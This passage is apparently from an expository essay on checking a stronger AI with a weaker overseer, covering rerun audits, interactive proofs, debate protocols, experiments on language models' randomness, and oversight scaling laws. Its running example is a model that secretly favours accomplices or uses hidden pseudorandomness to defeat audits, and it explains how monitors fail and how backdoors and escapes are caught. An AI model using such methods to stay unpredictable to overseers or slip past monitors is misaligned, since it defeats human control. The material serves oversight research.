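For the insurer, a rate of 1 per cent means about ten reruns a day. An overseer with a hundredth of the model's total compute could do these reruns if its machine can run the model at all, because it can spend a hundred times as long on each selected claim as the model did.

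False alarms, where an honest run doesn't match its rerun, should be rare enough not to obscure the real ones. If the 10,000 matching runs in *EigenAI* count as independent, the false alarm rate on one type of chip is probably below 0.03 per cent. At ten reruns a day, that would mean fewer than one false alarm every eleven months on average.

A matching rerun shows that the model followed the recorded computation. A mismatch would expose an operator who had secretly switched to a cheaper model, or someone who had altered an answer after the model gave it. But a match doesn't show that the computation was benign. If the weights make the model favour accomplices, every rerun will favour them too and match the record. The audits in the inspection game have to detect departures from the intended policy, and a plain rerun can't do that.

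Reruns can reveal more if the overseer changes something, such as the sampler's seed. Suppose a model is meant to settle borderline claims with the sampler's coin tosses but secretly uses a pseudorandom function of the claim's code. If each claim came up only once, no efficient test of the model's answers would expose this. But the overseer can submit one borderline claim 20 times, with a different sampler seed each time. The pseudorandom function would give the same answer every time, while coin tosses would do so with a probability of only about two in a million.

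The overseer can also change details of the claim. To find out whether the model favours a certain claimant, the overseer could run a borderline claim 400 times under that claimant's name and 400 times under other names, with a fresh seed each time. A difference of ten percentage points in the approval rates would be nearly three standard deviations. This test takes 800 runs for one claim, and the overseer has to suspect already that names matter.

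### Checking without predicting

A rerun takes the overseer as much computation as the original action, so a check that takes less would be valuable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can reliably separate harmful requests from innocent ones. An interactive proof is another kind of check, in which the stronger party does most of the computation. The overseer, acting as a weak verifier, asks the model, acting as a powerful prover, a series of questions that the model could hardly answer consistently if its claim were false.

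#### How a small verifier checks a huge sum

A standard protocol called sum-check shows how this is possible. Let g be a polynomial in 40 variables, with degree at most 2 in each. The model outputs a claimed value for the sum of g over all 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The model and the overseer both do their arithmetic modulo a prime close to 2⁶¹.

1. The model sends a polynomial s₁(X). It should equal the sum with the first variable left as X and the others still running over 0 and 1.
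2. The overseer checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total. Only then does it pick a random number r₁ and send it to the model.
3. The model must now defend s₁(r₁) as the correct sum with the first variable fixed at r₁. This is the same kind of claim with one variable fewer, so the two sides repeat the steps.
4. After 40 rounds every variable has a fixed value. The overseer computes g once at that point and compares the result with the model's last claim.

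If the total is false, the model can pass step 2 only by sending a polynomial that differs from the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so these two almost certainly differ at the random point r₁, which makes the model's next claim false too. Over 40 rounds, the chance that a false total passes every check is at most 80/2⁶¹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. More compute doesn't improve the model's chance, because it has to send each polynomial before it receives the random number for that round.

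*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) uses this method to check a circuit layer by layer. The overseer reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which it already has. The prover's work grows polynomially with the size of the circuit. The overseer's work grows roughly in proportion to the input length times a polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. The overseer therefore saves most on wide circuits with few layers, and may save nothing on a long chain of steps that the model must do in order.

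The overseer also needs a short description of the circuit, since it doesn't have time to read the whole thing. A network with billions of weights has no such description, but Goldwasser and colleagues can handle circuits without one if the verifier does some longer work in advance. The overseer could then check that the recorded model answers yes to a given claim with a given seed. Like a rerun, this proves that the model followed the computation, but it doesn't show whether the claim should have been paid.

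#### Debate

Deciding whether a claim deserves payment may require human judgement, for example about whether a photograph shows an old crack or a new one. But proofs like the one above need a precise mathematical definition of every step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that consults an outside judge. If the conclusion could depend on any one of 10,000 judgements, the verifier would have to check them all.

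*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a second strong model. One debater writes out its whole argument, which might have 10,000 steps. The other disputes one step, and a person checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed regardless of the argument's length. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited compute.

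The fixed number of judgements can be large when people disagree. The protocol for that case has a sensitivity K, meaning that if the odds of each judgement shift by some small amount, the odds of the conclusion shift by at most K times as much. The number of judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, but with the paper's constants it is about 20 million even for K = 1. The honest debater must also be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full with enough time.

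Shorter arguments are open to a trick called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater might argue that a 600-digit number is prime by splitting the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime. But if it is the product of two large primes, neither debater can find a factor, so the honest one can't tell which of the ten claims is false.

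*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the honest side express uncertainty instead. A prover splits a question into parts, and an estimator gives odds for each part. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the odds are wrong and says whether they are too high or too low. The process repeats on that part until it reaches a question that a person can judge. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor, and a prover that couldn't find the factor either would gain little by disputing those odds.

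The estimator resembles the 2009 forecaster, because it needs odds that the prover can't tell from the truth. It can achieve this with a circuit that consults the prover on the order of

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d²/η²

times, where q is the number of parts at each split, n the length of the question, d the number of levels, and η the error allowed. The factor 2³𐞥 is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so each split must have few parts. The weak overseer therefore has to supply an estimator that does more work than the model it is checking. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it finds one by consulting the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it.

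An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the odds of its parts change. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. If each supporting study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4 per cent. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but it doesn't reward false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

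#### A single prover after all

Debate needs two models of about equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues show that one model is enough if its conclusion would stay the same even when up to a fraction ε of the judgements behind it are wrong. The model first commits to its full list of questions and answers by sending a short code computed from the list, so it can't change the list later. It then proves that these answers lead to its conclusion, and the overseer asks a person a random selection of the questions.

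If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong answer. This is the rerun calculation with the numbers swapped. The overseer needs on the order of 1/ε judgements, however many the model used. The proof is secure only against models that run in polynomial time, but Chen and colleagues give a slower version that is secure against any model.

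| Method | Work for the strong side | Work for the overseer | Claims it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Polynomial in the size of the computation | Nearly proportional to the input, if the circuit has few layers | Exact computations |
| Doubly-efficient debate | About T log T steps for each of two models | A fixed number of human judgements | Arguments that a person could check in full |
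| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator does many times the prover's work | One human judgement per debate | Conclusions with a stable argument |
| Single prover with spot checks | Polynomial in the size of the computation | About 1/ε human judgements | Conclusions that survive a few wrong judgements |

Borderline claims are the hardest to check with the last two methods, because a single doubtful judgement may change the answer from yes to no. A model could give a stable argument that such a claim is borderline, but often could not give one that the answer is yes.

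## How well current models randomise and predict each other

A model can keep an overseer's forecasts at 50 per cent only if its answers are random, or at least look random. Ordinary sampling gives a language model fresh random bits at every token, but in experiments current models use those bits poorly.

### Tossing a coin in your head

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each. They made each choice in a new conversation and reasoned before answering. Averaged over nine probabilities, the frequencies of their choices differed from the stated probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. None did better than a program that always picks the likelier letter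 and splits its picks evenly when the odds are equal, which would be off by 15.4 points.

Reasoning didn't help the models randomise. Qwen3.8 was off by 9.1 points when it answered at once and by 18.4 when it reasoned first. Haiku and Gemini, which always reasoned, picked the likelier letter every time the odds were unequal.

When asked to choose between two letters with equal odds, Gemini picked the one listed second more often. It picked the letter named in the instruction 51 per cent of the time overall, but 35 per cent of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67 per cent when the prompt listed it second. An overseer that only counted the answers would put the odds at 50 per cent, while one that also looked at the order would predict about 66 per cent of the answers correctly.

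Showing the models their previous choices made their totals more even but each choice easier to predict. At equal odds, five of the six models switched letters from one choice to the next 80 to 99 per cent of the time, so an overseer that always predicted a switch would be right about them at least 80 per cent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48.

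People make similar mistakes, and exploiting them takes very little hardware. At Bell Labs in the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine that played matching pennies against people and won more often than it lost. Shannon's machine distinguished only eight situations, such as the player winning, repeating the same choice and winning again. It remembered what the player had done the last two times each situation came up, and guessed at random if it found no pattern. The rule that extra compute doesn't help against a fair coin doesn't apply to opponents who wrongly believe they are choosing at random.

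### Knowing the odds and playing them

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies in which one of a player's two winning outcomes pays up to four times as much as the other. That player should still pick each option half the time, so that the opponent can't gain by favouring either one. But when the prize was largest, every model chose the better-paid option at least 95 per cent of the time. People in a 2001 experiment chose it 96 per cent of the time.

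In at least 48 of the 68 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium odds but then argued for a single option instead of randomising.

A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 almost eliminated the errors when Foster prescribed the odds. It helped less in the game, where the models had to choose both the odds and whether to use the tool:

| Model | Prescribed odds, no tool | Prescribed odds, with tool | Game, with tool |
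|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

The numbers are average errors in percentage points. Even a perfect randomiser would have an error of 1 to 2.5 points in samples of this size. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 per cent of its decisions in the two versions of the game with unequal prizes. An opponent that studied half of each model's answers and then played against the other half would have earned 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. It would have had no measurable gain against the other two, Haiku and Luna.

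A player can therefore guarantee an even score in matching pennies only if it has a private source of randomness and also chooses the right odds.

### When the overseer needs to be random

Random auditing fails in the same way if the overseer is a language model that picks the audits itself, without a random number generator. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit their choices. They repeated the request 1,024 times. If every server is equally likely to be inspected, an attacker that picks one server succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An attacker that always picked the server a model inspected least would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time against one model and 99.9 per cent against the other two.

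In the insurer's auditing example, the overseer had to audit at least 5 per cent of every kind of claim to remove the model's incentive to deviate. If it audited only 0.1 per cent of one kind, each deviation on those claims would still be worth 98 per cent of the full gain.

The answers still failed statistical tests at every temperature Gu and colleagues tried. Temperature controls how evenly the sampler spreads its choices over the possible tokens, and at very high values the models often failed to give a usable answer. Training after the initial phase may partly explain why the answers aren't random. When Qwen3-8B had to name a random digit without reasoning, it put 97 per cent of its probability on two digits. Before the later training, the model gave each digit between 5 and 14 per cent.

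The same models could use randomness supplied to them. Given a random number in the prompt, all but the smallest Qwen3 models correctly used it to choose evenly among ten digits. Given a seed and the code for a simple pseudorandom generator, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated its output correctly more than 90 per cent of the time without tools. But when the models had to make up the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds rather than choosing at random.

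Letting a model write code doesn't guarantee a random seed either. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the models called Python's random number function but got the same result run after run, probably because the system running the code fixed the seed. Telling the models to seed from the current time helped those that reliably followed the instruction. But a time-based seed is easy to guess, because an overseer that knows roughly when the code ran can try every possible time.

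How well a model randomises depends on the task and the language. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models tossed nearly fair coins in one language and almost always gave the same answer in another. Most models favoured ±3 and ±7 when asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, but most of them produced four-digit PINs that were close to evenly distributed. Prompting may help, and *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a method called verbalized rejection sampling to reduce the bias in coin flips.

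A model's particular biases may be enough to identify it. *FLIPS* (2026) uses these biases to fingerprint models, applying a standard set of NIST tests to the sequences they produce.

All these models were trying to follow an instruction to be random, so their failures reflect what they can do now, without special training. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers successfully trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to use randomness. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model trained to be unpredictable would have the same biases.

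### Learning a generator from its output

If a model computes its random-looking answers, an overseer's chances depend on the generator. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m.

The modulus m sets the size of the generator, since every number is smaller than m. For example, with a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 1, the sequence is

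1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then it repeats. It looks irregular, but the numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders on division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. If the insurer's model answered yes whenever the number was odd, it would simply alternate between yes and no.

The same thing happens at larger sizes. When m is a power of two and the generator runs through all m numbers before repeating, the kth binary digit from the right repeats every 2ᵏ steps. Tao and colleagues found that their transformers use this repetition to predict the next number. A transformer looks back 2ᵏ steps, with k as large as the visible sequence allows, copies the last k digits and works out the rest from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the length of the visible sequence reaches a power of two.

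A transformer trained on a single modulus could predict sequences with values of a and c it had never seen, and this worked for moduli up to 2³². With moduli it hadn't seen in training, the method worked up to 2¹⁶.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, turned to permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number before releasing it. NumPy, a widely used Python library, has one as its default generator. Their transformers learned these up to m = 2²², but needed longer sequences:

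| Generator | Largest modulus learned | Numbers needed for accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, familiar modulus | 2³² | Grows roughly as m^(1/4) |
| Linear, unfamiliar modulus | 2¹⁶ | Grows roughly as m^(1/4) to m^(1/3) |
| Permuted | 2²² | About ½√m, or 1,024 at the largest size |

Hiding most of a generator's output gave little protection against prediction. When Tao and Barkeshli released only the top binary digit of a linear generator with m = 2¹⁶, their transformer predicted it with 95 per cent accuracy after about 256 steps. An overseer watching yes-or-no answers would also see only one binary digit per answer.

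The data needed to predict a generator grows exponentially with the length of its internal state, because √m doubles with every two binary digits added to m. NumPy's default generator uses m = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held at that size, a transformer would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, or 25 trillion years of the insurer's claims. Training also got harder as m grew. At m = 2²⁰, a transformer trained from scratch ended at only 4 per cent accuracy, and training succeeded only when it began with smaller generators.

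NumPy's generator still isn't secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage that recovers its internal state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack uses the generator's algebra and requires the attacker to know the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling rule. A transformer's failure to learn a generator is therefore weak evidence that nobody can predict it.

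Success at predicting simple pseudorandom generators doesn't carry over to cryptographic ones. Simple generators have regularities that a predictor can find, such as digits that repeat in short cycles, while a secure cryptographic generator has none that an efficient program can use. Tao and Barkeshli leave tests on cryptographic generators to future work. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on shortened outputs of the Mersenne Twister, a popular generator that isn't cryptographic.

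### Small models forecasting large ones

Language model companies already use small models to predict large ones in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The share of tokens accepted, called the acceptance rate, gives a baseline for how predictable the large model is when it isn't trying to avoid prediction.

The standard rule for accepting a token makes this rate easy to interpret. Suppose the small model gives token v a probability q(v), and the large model gives it p(v). The small model draws a token at random from q, and the large model accepts it with probability p(v)/q(v), or always if that ratio is above 1. The chance that it accepts is

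Σ q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − (statistical distance between p and q).

If the large model would pay a claim with probability 0.7 and the small model's estimate is 0.6, the acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.3 = 90 per cent.

The acceptance rate in speculative decoding measures how closely the small model's odds match the large model's, not how often the small model could predict the large model's answer. If both models give a borderline claim even odds, the acceptance rate is 100 per cent, yet separate draws from the two models would agree only half the time. Speculative decoding is therefore evidence about the kind of forecaster that Trevisan and colleagues proved to exist, and its wide use suggests that small models often estimate the next token's odds well.

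The acceptance rate can also be high for single tokens but low for whole texts. If the large model accepted each token with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would accept 20 in a row only 12 per cent of the time. An overseer usually wants to forecast the decision at the end of a long piece of reasoning, whereas the small model never has to forecast more than a few tokens ahead, because it is given the text the large model has already accepted.

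Models can also learn about an opponent from its play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared language models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. The models played 15 bots, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. The researchers then used an automated search to find short programs that imitated each player's behaviour. The programs that fitted the strongest language models tracked the opponent in more sophisticated ways than those that fitted people. This is relevant to Scriven's assumption that the avoider can work out the forecast, because a model may be able to learn a simple overseer's rule without seeing its program. The experiment didn't test this against an overseer with secret coins.

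### Overseeing across a gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model succeeds in overseeing a stronger one. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They then had models of different strengths play four games against each other and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

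| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge that picked at random would be right in half of the debates, so the 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

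The estimates assume that the overseer may close the gap in steps, by overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose the stronger model is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the game favours neither side when their general ratings are equal, the overseer wins 9 per cent of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points each, it wins 24 per cent × 24 per cent, or about 6 per cent. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and two steps succeed 76 per cent × 76 per cent, or about 58 per cent.

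The games differ in who benefits from more ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters weren't noticeably harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote programs that worked. Their working backdoors weren't harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues' results are the closest evidence here on whether a weaker overseer can recognise a bad action. We can't take a detection rate for the insurer's audits from them, because an attacker in these games can also lose by failing at its own task. The results rate models by Elo rather than by compute, so we can't use them to test the theorems about circuits of a given size. The models also acted as opponents only because a prompt told them to.

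### Measuring a monitor against the best possible one

An overseer may fail because it judges badly or because nobody could tell good from bad with the evidence it has. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates these causes. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts when the model behaves correctly, and P₁ the distribution when it misbehaves. A monitor reads one transcript and either approves or blocks it. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two kinds. If A is the set of transcripts it approves, that average is

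½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV is the statistical distance. No amount of compute can raise a monitor above this limit. If the distance is 0, the limit is 50 per cent, and if it is ½, the limit is 75 per cent.

In Xu's experiment, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor must decide whether the answer belongs to that user or has leaked from another customer's data. When the two customers' addresses are equally plausible, the distance is 0. When every leak is the wrong kind of answer, such as a blood group given as an address, the distance is 1, and a 20-line program gets every case right.

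Nine language models acting as monitors scored about 50 per cent at distance 0, which is the best possible. At distance 1, the transcript contained everything they needed to score 100 per cent, but they averaged only 60.9, so the whole shortfall of 39.1 points came from the monitors. Seven of the models then received one extra sentence telling them to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing. Their average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, which closed 61 per cent of their gap to a perfect score. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points.

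Xu found no link between a monitor's general ability and the size of its gap, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so none is among today's strongest. The result is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that ability matters, because the check in Xu's task is trivial once a monitor knows to make it.

Xu also gives a limit for monitors that can use only certain tests, replacing TV with the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that those tests can achieve. If those are all the tests an overseer can run within its compute budget, this value is the advantage used to define computational indistinguishability. A secure generator keeps that advantage close to zero, so even an overseer that makes the best use of its compute will score about 50 per cent against one.

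#### A second run

Running the model again can supply evidence that one transcript doesn't contain. Xu gave monitors a second run of the same request, made after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changed too, it had leaked. The monitors did well only if they also had an explicit rule for comparing the runs:

| What the monitor had | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
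| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct answer from the records | 68.2% | 100% |

When monitors imagined the second run, the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time, mostly because the monitors repeated the answer they had already seen. This supports rerunning the model over forecasting its answer, but only for faults that depend on something the overseer can change. The overseer also has to choose what to compare. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7 per cent of replies without leaks, because wording varies harmlessly between runs.

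An earlier version of Xu's test shows how hard it is to establish that two distributions are indistinguishable. Two strong language models examined all 40 of its scenarios and certified that a single transcript couldn't reveal a leak. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Xu withdrew three findings and rebuilt the test so that a coin toss decided which value was the leak.
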